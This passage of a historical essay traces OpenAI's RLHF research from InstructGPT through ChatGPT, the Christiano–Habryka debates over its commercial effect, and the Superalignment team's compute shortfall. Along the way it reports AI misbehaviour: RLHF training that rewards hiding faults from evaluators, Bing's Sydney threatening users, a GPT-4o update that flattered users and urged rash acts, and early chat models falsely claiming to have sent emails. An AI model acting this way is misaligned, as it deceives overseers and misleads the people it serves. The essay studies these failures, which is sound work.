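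The supervised models evidently sold, since half the API's traffic had moved to InstructGPT even before it became the default. So it is hard to argue that OpenAI needed reinforcement learning, rather than a cheaper method, to have a product in 2021. This suggests that OpenAI did the reinforcement learning work for research, though the evidence would look the same if the company had wanted RLHF for its customers all along and was waiting until it worked well enough. But a commercial motive can fully explain the money spent on labelers, because their answers and ratings went into the product from the start.

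### Whether OpenAI misled its readers

Few outsiders noticed the footnote. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrects its writer's earlier claim that RLHF caused text-davinci-002 to give nearly the same answer over and over. The writer had discussed this with dozens of people for months, and none of them objected that the model hadn't been trained with RLHF. After learning this from several sources in late 2022, the writer published the correction and apologized for helping to spread the mistake.

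One critic later accused OpenAI of lying about this for ten months, or at least of being extremely misleading, and challenged others to name one person who had read the announcement correctly. The main text is easy to misread. In it, OpenAI describes RLHF, refers to "the resulting InstructGPT models", and then says that "these InstructGPT models" are now the default. The paper also uses the name InstructGPT for its RLHF models.

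A defender replied that OpenAI had never explicitly said the models were the same, and that a careful reader of its documentation could have avoided the mistake. The defender conceded that OpenAI as an organization had done little to clear up the confusion, though individual researchers had helped.

The footnote makes "lied" hard to defend, since people who want to hide a difference don't usually publish it. "Misleading" is fair, because a reader who found the footnote would have learned that the method was different, but not that it left out reinforcement learning, and "slightly" understates that difference. Lowe and Leike, who led the alignment team, wrote the announcement. They had reason to want credit for the first use of their research in a product, and the company had reason to want its product associated with safety, but nothing public shows that anyone set out to deceive.

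The episode makes the announcement weaker evidence. The announcement presented the new default model as the first application of OpenAI's alignment research to its product. That was true of the human feedback, but the model still lacked the part of the method that had distinguished the team's work since 2017.

### Reinforcement learning reaches the product

That part arrived with text-davinci-003. OpenAI's email to customers, quoted in Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, said the model wrote better, handled more complex instructions and was better at producing longer texts. None of these improvements concerns truthfulness or harm, which OpenAI had stressed in January. Companies naturally write to customers about what customers want, so the email shows how OpenAI sold RLHF but is little evidence of why it had funded the research.

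Scale AI supplied human feedback for text-davinci-003 and sold software for using it, so it had an interest in the model doing well, but not all its test results were favorable. It had text-davinci-003 and the older text-davinci-002 sort 250 Yelp reviews into positive, negative and neutral. With four examples in the prompt, the new model got 87.2 percent right and the old one got 91.6 percent, a difference of 11 reviews. Without examples, the new model's accuracy was more than 30 percent higher than the old one's, and about as good as the old one's with examples, so customers could now skip writing examples, the step that had made GPT-3 so awkward to use.

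The new model was also wordy. Its summaries were about 65 percent longer, and when Scale AI asked for a single sentence, it averaged 42 words, compared with 23 for text-davinci-002. Labelers had already preferred longer summaries in 2020, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists excessive length as a common sign of too much RLHF.

These tests can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning because, as OpenAI warned, its models might also differ in their training data. But they do suggest that RLHF now offered customers something they would pay for. Whatever its original reason for investing in RLHF, OpenAI had a clear commercial reason to continue by late November 2022.

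## The dispute over motives and commercial value, 2022–2023

By August 2022, three months before OpenAI's customers got a model trained with reinforcement learning, outsiders were questioning whether the company's alignment researchers were doing alignment research. Much of this argument took place in the comments under a post Jacob Hilton published that month on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where alignment researchers discuss their work. After ChatGPT came out that November, the argument shifted to how much RLHF was worth commercially and whether the researchers should have foreseen it.

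### What Hilton said about his employer

Hilton had led WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web to answer questions and cited the pages it used. In *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, he described the same split between short-term and longer-term alignment teams as Lowe did, and listed both InstructGPT and WebGPT as alignment research. Because Leike and Lowe gave him feedback on a draft, the list probably reflects how the alignment teams saw their own projects, but it isn't an independent check on what Leike and Lowe said.

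He acknowledged that most OpenAI employees hadn't joined mainly to reduce existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. His impression, not based on a survey, was that this motive was more common among people who had joined to work on safety. He believed that OpenAI's leaders cared about existential risk, among other things, and that they released models both to earn revenue and to learn about safety.

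In May 2024, more than a year after leaving OpenAI, Hilton revised some of this, writing that he was "less sure about what OpenAI leadership believed or cared about". He still stood by his claim that researchers largely chose their own directions. The note of March 2026 roughly endorses what he wrote in 2024. Because he stood by it, his claim about researchers is better evidence than his claim about the leaders.

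Few other former employees joined the discussion. One commenter pointed out that some had signed non-disparagement agreements with OpenAI, so their silence doesn't mean that they agreed with Hilton. One former employee who did comment thought that the company was "significantly driven by the desire to do something impactful" and to enjoy the short-term benefits of AI. Someone with that motive might have funded RLHF without caring much about long-term safety or revenue.

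### Inferring motives from effects

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to Hilton's list. He called InstructGPT "almost fully capabilities research" and thought people were working on it mainly for that reason, not because of existential risk. He thought the project was mainly meant to make the API more useful, which "straightforwardly makes OpenAI more money".

InstructGPT's emphasis on customers' requests and helpfulness gives Habryka's view some support. But his contrast between capabilities and existential risk leaves out researchers who wanted present-day models to do what people ask and considered that alignment. Lowe described his team's work in roughly those terms.

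Neel Nanda, an alignment researcher, replied that Habryka had confused three claims: that InstructGPT advanced capabilities more than safety, that working on it was a poor choice for someone worried about extinction, and that its researchers had *wanted* to advance capabilities. He argued that the first two, even if true, would not show the third. Nanda believed that several of the researchers cared a lot about safety, including the paper's first two authors. He guessed that InstructGPT had been mildly good for the world, mostly because it got more people to invest in doing RLHF well.

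Habryka accepted that guessing at motives was risky, but he thought he had to do it because what people at OpenAI would do with a very powerful AI system would depend on what they wanted. He admitted he was surprised to learn that people he knew, and believed to be motivated by safety, had driven WebGPT. Even so, he said he had predicted the behavior of most people at OpenAI better by assuming that they liked doing impressive work on capabilities, sometimes with "a thin safety veneer on top".

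A record of good predictions would be evidence, but Habryka didn't list the predictions. He also applied the rule to "the vast majority" of OpenAI's staff, most of whom did not work on alignment. The rule could be right about most staff but still be wrong about the small team that developed RLHF, as it had been about the WebGPT team.

### Wentworth's charge of lip service

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, was harsher, saying that all of OpenAI's RLHF work was "basically capabilities work" by people who paid lip service to alignment. He also thought it made alignment harder. RLHF rewards whatever evaluators approve of, so it also rewards behavior that hides faults from them. The simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object had earned approval this way. Wentworth worried that training would remove only the failures people could see, leaving them no warning before a disaster.

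Christiano objected to the phrase "lip service". He replied that many machine-learning researchers thought Wentworth's own research was useless and could just as easily say that Wentworth wasn't really working on alignment. He thought it would be more accurate to say that both sides were working on alignment but disagreed about what would help.

Wentworth answered that he didn't use the phrase for everyone he disagreed with. He suspected that the RLHF researchers had seen a chance to do prestigious, well-paid work with a loose connection to alignment, and had come up with the safety argument afterward. He would withdraw the charge if someone on the team had:

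- thought that AI had a decent chance of causing human extinction,
- honestly believed that developing and popularizing RLHF would reduce that chance, and
- chosen to work on RLHF for that reason.

He added that they must have considered the question seriously enough for the answer to stop the project.

Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, doubted that Wentworth understood why anyone would believe in this kind of research. Wentworth tried to state the case with an analogy to computer chips. Engineers started with features about a millimeter wide and shrank them gradually, solving a few new problems at each size, because too many things would have gone wrong at once if they had started at ten nanometers. Alignment researchers could likewise fix weak AI systems first and deal with new problems as the systems grew stronger. Ngo thought this was a pretty good statement of the view.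 Wentworth still rejected it because he thought humanity would probably survive anyway if gradual fixes were enough.

The exchange shows that someone could sincerely expect RLHF to reduce the danger, but it doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI did. Hilton then wrote that he had led WebGPT to explore ideas for scalable oversight and truthfulness. Wentworth found this insufficient because Hilton hadn't said whether the team had asked if the project would reduce the risk of extinction, or whether the team would have stopped if the answer had been no.

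Christiano said he had talked with the WebGPT team early on, when its members were wondering whether the project was dangerous, and had told them that the case for danger was weak. He believed the project probably wouldn't have gone ahead if the arguments against it had been more convincing. This evidence persuaded Wentworth, who apologized and wrote that the team "actually was trying to solve problems which kill us". He still thought RLHF made alignment harder.

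This retraction is often relevant to arguments about InstructGPT, but the conversations behind it were about WebGPT. One commenter referred to them as discussions before "the GPT-3 work", which could easily suggest InstructGPT. The worry was also specific to WebGPT. Habryka called it "reinforcement learning on the internet" and feared it would lead to systems more capable of acting on their own and harder to supervise. Christiano replied that the model learned only from human ratings of its answers and browsing, so it had no reason to pursue long-term effects on the web. InstructGPT had no web access, and the main objection to it was that it would make AI more profitable.

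Christiano warned against generalizing from WebGPT. He no longer worked at OpenAI and said he had only indirect knowledge of how it made decisions. He also couldn't remember which of his conversations had taken place early in the project and which shortly before the paper. He thought the decision to train WebGPT was unusually responsive to objections, partly because of Hilton, and that OpenAI was fairly likely to take risks elsewhere despite good arguments against them.

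Schulman worked on both InstructGPT and WebGPT, and Christiano, who proposed InstructGPT, advised the WebGPT team. This overlap makes it somewhat more likely that the people behind InstructGPT had also thought about the dangers of their work. But nobody in the exchange described a moment when InstructGPT could have been abandoned for safety reasons.

Wentworth's test is also stricter than a test of motive needs to be. Someone who joins a charity to help people without checking whether it does more harm than good is careless but still sincere. Failing the test therefore wouldn't have proved that the RLHF researchers were insincere.

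### Where ChatGPT came from

ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT. Schulman told Patel that answering questions naturally turns into a conversation, because people have follow-up questions and the model sometimes needs clarification. After the first version of WebGPT, his team decided to make the next one a conversational assistant. They built it on GPT-3.5, which finished training in early 2022, and gave it a web browser. They later gave browsing less attention because the model already contained so much knowledge.

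OpenAI finished training GPT-4 that August, and the first versions trained to follow instructions impressed people at the company so much that they "forgot about chat for a little while". The team later returned to the chat assistant and combined its conversation data with data from the instruction-following models.

Schulman had practical reasons to prefer chat. Labelers found it hard to judge whether a model had continued a text helpfully, but they had an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should behave. Chat models also seemed more accurate about their own limits. Early versions would claim to have sent an email or called an Uber, but about 30 examples explaining that the model couldn't do such things largely fixed the problem. Schulman was excited that such simple methods could make progress on faults like made-up facts.

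A more honest assistant is both a better product and, by the InstructGPT team's definition, a more aligned model. When Schulman told Patel how ChatGPT came about, he didn't mention amplification, debate or any plan for supervising stronger systems. His account is good evidence that he wanted to build something useful and reliable, but it doesn't connect ChatGPT to Christiano's original program.

Heaven (2023) interviewed Schulman, Leike and two colleagues about three months after ChatGPT's launch for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* in MIT Technology Review. Liam Fedus, a scientist who worked on ChatGPT, said the team hadn't wanted to oversell it as "a big fundamental advance" because they had started from the same language model as InstructGPT and used a similar method, adding some conversations to the training data. The conversations turned out to help a lot.

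Schulman and Leike agreed that ChatGPT wasn't much more capable than earlier models. Schulman called it "more accessible and usable", while Leike said OpenAI had made it "more aligned with what humans want to do with it". Leike's examples included the chat interface and the model's attempts to be helpful. If a convenient interface counts as alignment, a reader can infer very little from the word about why someone built it.

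ChatGPT's refusals are more informative. InstructGPT had usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm, but Leike told Heaven that labelers now wanted ChatGPT to refuse tasks it wasn't supposed to do. Refusals can annoy users, so this is some evidence that the team put safety ahead of immediate helpfulness. But a company about to offer a chatbot to the public also has a commercial reason to avoid offensive or dangerous answers.

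The interviewees presented the launch mainly as a way to learn. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said that OpenAI had intended ChatGPT as a "research preview" and that the risk "felt fine" because GPT-3.5 produced the same unwanted outputs. Schulman said that you can't wait for a perfect system, and that limited tests had shown ChatGPT to be somewhat more factual and safer than other models.

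Nobody at OpenAI seems to have expected ChatGPT to become as popular as it did. According to a press account quoted by the programmer Willison (2023), some employees bet on how many people would use it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president announced a million users within five days. The bets support the team's statements that it was surprised, but they don't show that OpenAI had no commercial hopes for the product, since 100,000 users in a week would still have been a good start.

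Two months before ChatGPT's release, Altman saw releasing a model as a way to hold back competitors, a reason that none of the four people interviewed by Heaven gave. In an email to OpenAI's board on October 1, 2022, he proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it before a rival did, and he thought that such releases made it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The email, quoted in Willison (2026), became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. It doesn't mention ChatGPT or RLHF.

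### Did RLHF matter commercially?

In January 2023, Christiano published a defense of his work on RLHF, mostly in response to people who said it had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous AI closer. He wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now".

Habryka found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's release. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and so deserved most of the credit for ChatGPT's success. He said he had argued for two years that RLHF was removing a bottleneck to commercialization, because language models were already capable but hard to sell until they behaved as users wanted.

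Christiano pointed out that OpenAI had also improved the underlying model, from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5. He saw only a modest difference in a fairer comparison, between text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained without reinforcement learning, and text-davinci-003. He attributed ChatGPT's success mainly to its training as a conversational assistant, its easy access for ordinary people, and the public's surprise at how much language models had improved since 2020.

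People at OpenAI have since given similar explanations. On OpenAI's podcast in 2025, one speaker recalled that ChatGPT's test results looked the same as those of a model that had been out for months, "but we just put the interface in here" and users didn't have to prompt as much. The point about the interface favors Christiano, but the point about prompting is less clear, because OpenAI's training with human feedback was meant to reduce the need for clever prompts.

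Other people in the discussion disagreed about how different ChatGPT felt. One thought a journalist or investor would have been just as impressed by a chatbot made with imitation and clever prompts. Another had run small, informal Turing tests on text-davinci-002 with poor results, and found ChatGPT clearly better at dialogue on the day it came out. But ChatGPT also had new conversational data and seemed to remember more of a conversation, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

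#### Whether imitation would have been enough

Christiano thought that supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect. Habryka doubted that OpenAI could easily have written enough good examples, especially to stop a chatbot from making the kind of controversial statements that had ruined earlier chatbots. Christiano answered that OpenAI had almost certainly used written examples for ChatGPT too, and that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were much weaker.

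InstructGPT's labelers had preferred outputs from models trained with RLHF to those from supervised fine-tuning alone, but that result doesn't show how many customers OpenAI would have lost with the cheaper method. One commenter suggested that the two methods might differ little in the quality of their best answers and much more in how often they gave terrible ones. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot might care more about the frequency of terrible answers, and labelers' average preferences could hide that difference.

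Schulman gave a more specific answer in 2024, when Patel asked whether an outsider could have made ChatGPT by fine-tuning an OpenAI model. He didn't think a single round of training on human-written answers would have been enough, because a model has trouble matching such data perfectly. He thought several rounds in which people edited the model's own answers could have come "pretty close", though this would have taken real work. He also thought text-davinci-003 with a chat interface would have come "decently close".

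Schulman's answer partly supports both men. If he is correct, Christiano was right that OpenAI could have done without reinforcement learning, but simple imitation would not have fully replaced it. Schulman described the alternative as something "that looks a bit more like RL", since people would still have had to respond repeatedly to the model's output. OpenAI had already sold a model, text-davinci-002, trained by a method between imitation and reinforcement learning.

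He also credited later gains to this stage of training. Patel noted that by 2024 the current GPT-4 had an Elo score about 100 points higher than the original, and Schulman said that most of the increase came from post-training, meaning everything done to a model after it has learned to predict text. On the standard Elo scale, the newer model's expected score against the older one would be:

1 / (1 + 10^(−100/400)) ≈ 0.64

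People would prefer the newer model's answer about 64 percent of the time if there were no ties. That is a substantial gain for a product, but Schulman attributed it to more and better data, repeated rounds of deployment and new kinds of annotation. He didn't say how much came from RLHF.

#### Whether others would have done it

Christiano also argued that someone else, such as Schulman's team, would have developed RLHF for language models once it was worth enough money. Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models because of GPT-3's success, so Christiano thought he would "pretty obviously" have developed RLHF or something equally good.

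Habryka wanted an example from outside Christiano's circle. He knew of only one other laboratory focused on capabilities that had built its own RLHF system in the two and a half years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. That was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. He also thought Schulman cared about safety and would have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it was removing a commercial bottleneck. Christiano doubted this because Schulman "wants to make useful stuff".

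No laboratory unconnected to OpenAI had adopted RLHF, which is good evidence that the method wasn't about to become widespread in 2022, but weaker evidence about what would have happened without OpenAI's work. Other companies could read OpenAI's papers and may have been waiting to see whether the method worked. FLAN and T0 show that some were already training models to follow instructions by other means. Christiano thought that if nobody else had adopted RLHF, the most likely reason would have been that such alternatives worked just as well.

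If others would soon have developed RLHF anyway, as Christiano argued, doing it early may not have helped alignment much either. He answered that an early start let researchers move on sooner to harder problems, and steered the field toward a cleaner method than the improvised fixes it might otherwise have used. But he conceded that most of the follow-up work hadn't gone well with GPT-3. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting with a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. In hindsight, he thought the best argument against the impact of his work was that alignment researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF.

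### Ten billion dollars and a few weeks

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of additional investment in AI capabilities, because it had raised OpenAI's value and set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano called this unreasonable at first. He thought if Habryka gave every important event this much credit, the effects would add up to far more than the actual changes in investment.

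Habryka based his figures on a guess that total AI investment in 2023 would be between $200 billion and $500 billion, including spending inside companies such as Google. He thought this total could vary by about half from year to year, and that the success or failure of products explained about half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT's $10 billion would then be 8 to 20 percent of the part that depended on products, which seemed plausible for the most successful AI product to date.

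Christiano hadn't realized that Habryka was defining investment so broadly, and he now accepted an increase of 2 to 5 percent. He also pointed out, in Habryka's favor, that the variances of independent causes add, rather than their sizes. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, 100 independent causes could each change it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

The inputs were still guesses. Another commenter calculated that four large companies investing $50 billion each would each need about 55,000 people working on AI, assuming an average salary of $300,000 and two dollars of capital for every dollar of pay. This commenter thought $50 billion was a more realistic total for all the major companies together, which would make the same $10 billion a much larger share.

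They also converted the money into time, meaning how much sooner the world would get artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can:

| Question | Habryka | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| How much sooner because of ChatGPT? | 8 to 16 weeks | 1 to 4 weeks |
| How much of ChatGPT's effect came from RLHF? | At least half | Little, since supervised training would have done almost as well |

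Habryka's figure was higher partly because he thought money attracted by ChatGPT would go more directly toward general intelligence than most AI spending, and partly because he gave some weight to the possibility of a much worse race. If RLHF deserves half the credit, his estimate implies that it brought general intelligence forward by at least four to eight weeks. Christiano later guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, which included RLHF and early training of language models, had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

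Christiano also questioned whether a delay would have been useful. He argued that if companies had avoided making models helpful, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested more suddenly once they learned what it could do. He expected most of the useful safety work to happen later, with systems closer to being dangerous. He compared avoiding RLHF to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes would stay painful and voters would reject new ones. Habryka was more worried about the number of companies entering the race, because he expected Google and Microsoft to be less careful and harder to regulate than the existing laboratories.

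### Bing's Sydney chatbot

In early 2023, Microsoft released a Bing search chatbot known by its internal name, Sydney. Users soon published conversations in which it was hostile or threatening. Gwern Branwen, a well-known LessWrong commenter, guessed that Microsoft had trained it by supervised learning on chat transcripts, without RLHF. Habryka thought this settled much of the argument because, if Branwen was right, Microsoft had used the next-best method after RLHF and the resulting product was "economically unviable".

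Sydney is weak evidence because it differed from ChatGPT in several ways besides RLHF. OpenAI told Heaven that Bing ran on one of its "next-generation models", which Microsoft had customized for search. The chatbot also read web pages, so users could publish text about it and then have it find and react to that text. Branwen himself stressed this difference, but he also warned that scores on ordinary tests are a poor guide to what happens when thousands of people try to make a chatbot misbehave.

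Another commenter accepted Branwen's guess but thought that Microsoft had done the supervised training badly. Sydney often repeated itself, but text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's chatbot LaMDA did not, even though neither had RLHF training. Habryka offered to bet that Sydney would still fail far more badly than ChatGPT if Microsoft tried to fix it with more supervised training alone.

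Schulman later told Patel that the first versions of GPT-4 trained with OpenAI's instruction-following methods sometimes gave "pretty unhinged outputs" and weren't ready for release. He didn't specify exactly how OpenAI had trained those versions. If they had gone through RLHF, the method didn't guarantee good behavior from a new and more powerful model, and Sydney's behavior would be weak evidence that Microsoft had left RLHF out.

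Sydney showed that a chatbot's bad behavior could embarrass a large company and damage a product. This supports Habryka's broader claim that controlling a chatbot had commercial value, but it doesn't show that only RLHF could have provided that control.

### Foreseen, intended and actual effects

Even if Habryka's numbers were all correct, they measure RLHF's effects and don't show whether anyone intended them. People can foresee an effect without intending it, since they intend it only if they act in order to bring it about. A homeowner who installs a heat pump to save money may know that its noise will annoy the neighbors, but would happily choose a silent one at the same price. One way to test for an intention is therefore to ask whether the person would have acted differently without the effect.

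Some of the best evidence about Christiano's motives comes from Habryka, who recalled that in conversations before ChatGPT, Christiano had thought RLHF was unlikely to have such a large commercial effect. As Habryka remembered it, Christiano reasoned that if RLHF were a real bottleneck, more people focused on capabilities would have been working on it. Habryka warned that he might be misremembering, but he had no reason to invent a memory that made Christiano look more sincere. If Christiano expected little commercial benefit, that benefit can't have been his main reason for the work, even if his prediction was badly wrong.

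Habryka's recollection also shows that Christiano had heard the warning. He considered that RLHF might speed up commercialization but went ahead because he thought the effect would be small and the work worthwhile. A critic can reasonably call that decision mistaken or even reckless. But Christiano's answer in 2023 to whether he would have done the work without the commercial effect was clearly yes, since he saw that effect as a possible downside. His research before he joined OpenAI is consistent with this.

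Schulman is a harder case. Christiano and Habryka both respected his motives, but Christiano thought Schulman would have built a useful assistant regardless of the alignment argument, while Habryka thought a strong enough safety argument would have stopped him. Schulman's own accounts of ChatGPT fit Christiano's view better, since he talked mostly about making models easier to use and more reliable. Nobody reported putting Habryka's argument to Schulman while he was building ChatGPT, so there is no direct evidence of how he would have responded.

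The size of ChatGPT's success is almost irrelevant to why OpenAI's leaders invested in RLHF. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT reached a hundred million users in January 2023, but OpenAI's employees had guessed at most 100,000 in a week, so the company can't have funded RLHF five years earlier to reach that many. Its leaders could still have expected smaller commercial benefits. By January 2022 they knew that the instruction-following models were doing better in the market. From then on, they could foresee that training on human feedback would help OpenAI's business, whether or not that was why they kept paying for it.

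## What OpenAI funded after ChatGPT, 2023–2026

By Hilton's rough count in August 2022, OpenAI had 100 researchers working on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy, so about a fifth worked on alignment. The alignment researchers were split between what he called practical alignment, for the models OpenAI sold, and scalable alignment, for models that people can't supervise. The teams worked closely together, so money spent on either could help both.

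After ChatGPT, practical alignment work, which improved a product with millions of users, competed for computing power with research on supervising future models, which had no obvious customers. Leaders who had backed RLHF mainly as a step toward supervising stronger AI would have wanted to fund that research too.

In 2022, Hilton wrote that Sutskever had recently begun spending half his time on safety. Hilton also expected OpenAI's leaders to welcome talented researchers with new alignment projects. But most of the company's interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, had stopped after Chris Olah left to co-found Anthropic, even though several members of his team stayed.

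### RLHF as product work

From 2022 to 2024, Schulman co-led the post-training team, which developed the models for ChatGPT and the API, according to his biography at Stanford HAI, an AI institute. By then OpenAI was combining human feedback with other signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists rewards for ChatGPT's models based on whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behavior, and whether users like it.

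OpenAI wrote that review because an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, had made the model too sycophantic. The new version, which OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025, flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

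A simplified formula shows how this can happen. If w is the weight on user ratings, the total reward is

R = (1 − w) · r_main + w · r_users

Suppose someone describes a reckless business plan. A frank reply scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.2 on user ratings, and a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI didn't publish its weights.

| Weight on user ratings | Total for the frank reply | Total for the flattering reply |
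|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The flattering reply wins once the weight passes about 36 percent. The main reward still prefers frankness, but it no longer decides the outcome.

Before the release, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt "slightly off", although none explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company was already researching emotional reliance on its models, but that work hadn't become part of the release process, which included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the new version because a small group of users who tried it liked it. Within three days it was restoring the old version, and it later called the release "the wrong call".

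In this case, OpenAI gave more weight to customers' approval than to its own testers' doubts. It then withdrew the model even though trial users had liked it, which it would not have done if it cared only about their ratings, although a chatbot that encourages rash decisions is also a commercial liability. Christiano had foreseen this kind of failure, sycophancy, but the model was now being trained to win the approval of OpenAI's customers as well.

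OpenAI has long argued that releasing models teaches it about safety, and the episode partly supports this. The company said real use helps it find subtle problems that its tests miss. It had also learned how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier and would have struggled to discover in a laboratory. But this kind of learning depends on somebody noticing the problem. It helps much less with the bridge design that no engineer can check, the kind of case scalable alignment was meant to address.

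### The Superalignment team and its 20 percent

Seven months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI set up a team, led by Sutskever and Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), stated that RLHF relies on people's ability to supervise AI and therefore "will not scale to superintelligence". Christiano had long thought so, but now OpenAI was saying it about a method that had just become very valuable to the company. OpenAI would have had little reason to say this if it used "alignment" only as a flattering name for product tuning, though the announcement was also a recruiting notice and appealed for applicants three times.

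The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human, then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work. To do this, the team would use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, as in amplification and debate. It would also automate the search for bad behavior and for problems inside the models, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them. A system that can do alignment research can probably do other AI research too, so the plan's effects weren't limited to safety.

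Leike said most of the existing alignment team had joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), so OpenAI put people on the long-term problem. It also pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", which Leike called "not a small amount".

Less than a year later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to that. According to his half-dozen sources, the company's quarterly budgets gave the team far less, and its leaders' superiors routinely refused requests for extra computing power between budgets. Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Murati was among those involved in the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

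One source said that nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. The difference could be huge. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023, to take a round number, the possibilities that the source mentioned would work out like this:

| Meaning of the pledge | Chips in each of the first three years | Chips in the fourth year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20,000 | 20,000 |
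| 5% every year | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1% or 2% a year, then the rest | 1,000 to 2,000 | 14,000 to 17,000 |

On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing by May 2024 without breaking its pledge. In the announcement, OpenAI also promised the computing power to "solving the problem" and said it expected many teams to contribute, so work elsewhere in the company might have counted. The pledge covered only computing power secured by July 2023, so it would have shrunk as a share of the total whenever the company acquired more chips.

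These ambiguities about the 20 percent make it hard to prove a broken promise, but they don't explain why the leadership repeatedly turned down requests from a team it had described as vital. Kahn was told that the refusals had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. The team did publish one set of experiments, in December 2023, in which a weaker model successfully controlled a stronger one.

Company politics may account for part of the shortage. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman was reinstated, which left the team without anyone influential enough to argue for its share. Five of Kahn's sources said the problems got worse after that. Another said they had been there from the start, in which case the falling-out can't fully explain them.

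Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", according to Fortune (2024). This is consistent with the 2022 statement he helped write about InstructGPT's origins, which was about how a research project began rather than the leadership's priorities. His criticism of OpenAI's motives is also more credible because he had once defended them.

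When OpenAI disbanded its long-term safety team, it told Axios that it was integrating the team's research more deeply with its other research, and that this change had begun weeks before (*OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024). Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and argued for close feedback, rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took their reply to mean that they wanted to put much more effort into testing models under development than into theories about future ones.

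### A shortage that affected other research

Safety researchers wanted more chips, and so did others at OpenAI. Altman testified in 2026 that after ChatGPT came out, the company needed far more computing power, both for research and for the models the public was using (Lopatto, 2026). Research on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, would soon need more as well. In mid-2023, around the time of the Superalignment announcement, a project called RLSlow produced the first results that made OpenAI confident it could scale up the training of these models. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), now OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls spending that night at the office with a colleague, thinking less about products or benchmark scores than about how they would live to see machines smarter than themselves.

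Long-term capabilities research later struggled too. TechBriefly (2026) summarized a Financial Times report, based on 10 current and former employees, that OpenAI was moving resources from long-term research to ChatGPT. Jerry Tworek, who had led development of the reasoning model o1, one of the company's most important models, left that January to pursue research he said was "hard to do at OpenAI". His account suggests that Superalignment's shortage may have come partly from a general preference for work with near-term results. That preference would still be commercial, but it wouldn't require OpenAI to be particularly indifferent to safety.

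### Alignment work after Superalignment

More safety staff left in the months after Leike did. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that only about 16 remained of roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He said those who left were "individually giving up" rather than leaving together. His 30 and Hilton's 30 may not be the same people, so comparing the two figures doesn't measure how alignment staffing changed between 2022 and 2024.

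OpenAI continued to reorganize its safety and alignment work. It dissolved its AGI Readiness team in late 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, when Mission Alignment's leader, Josh Achiam, became chief futurist, according to Gizmodo. In July 2026 it put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left at the same time. In *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, Stan (2026) counted the reorganization as the second such merger in less than two years. Achiam also left, as did Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

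The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had also broken up its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI denied this to The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026), saying that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times and OpenAI agreed that separate specialists were responsible.

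There are reasonable arguments for spreading safety work across research teams. Specialists who sit with the engineers know the models better, and a company can easily ignore warnings from a separate department. But a separate team with its own budget is easier to check on. After OpenAI spread Superalignment's work across its research teams, outsiders could no longer tell how much computing power that work received.

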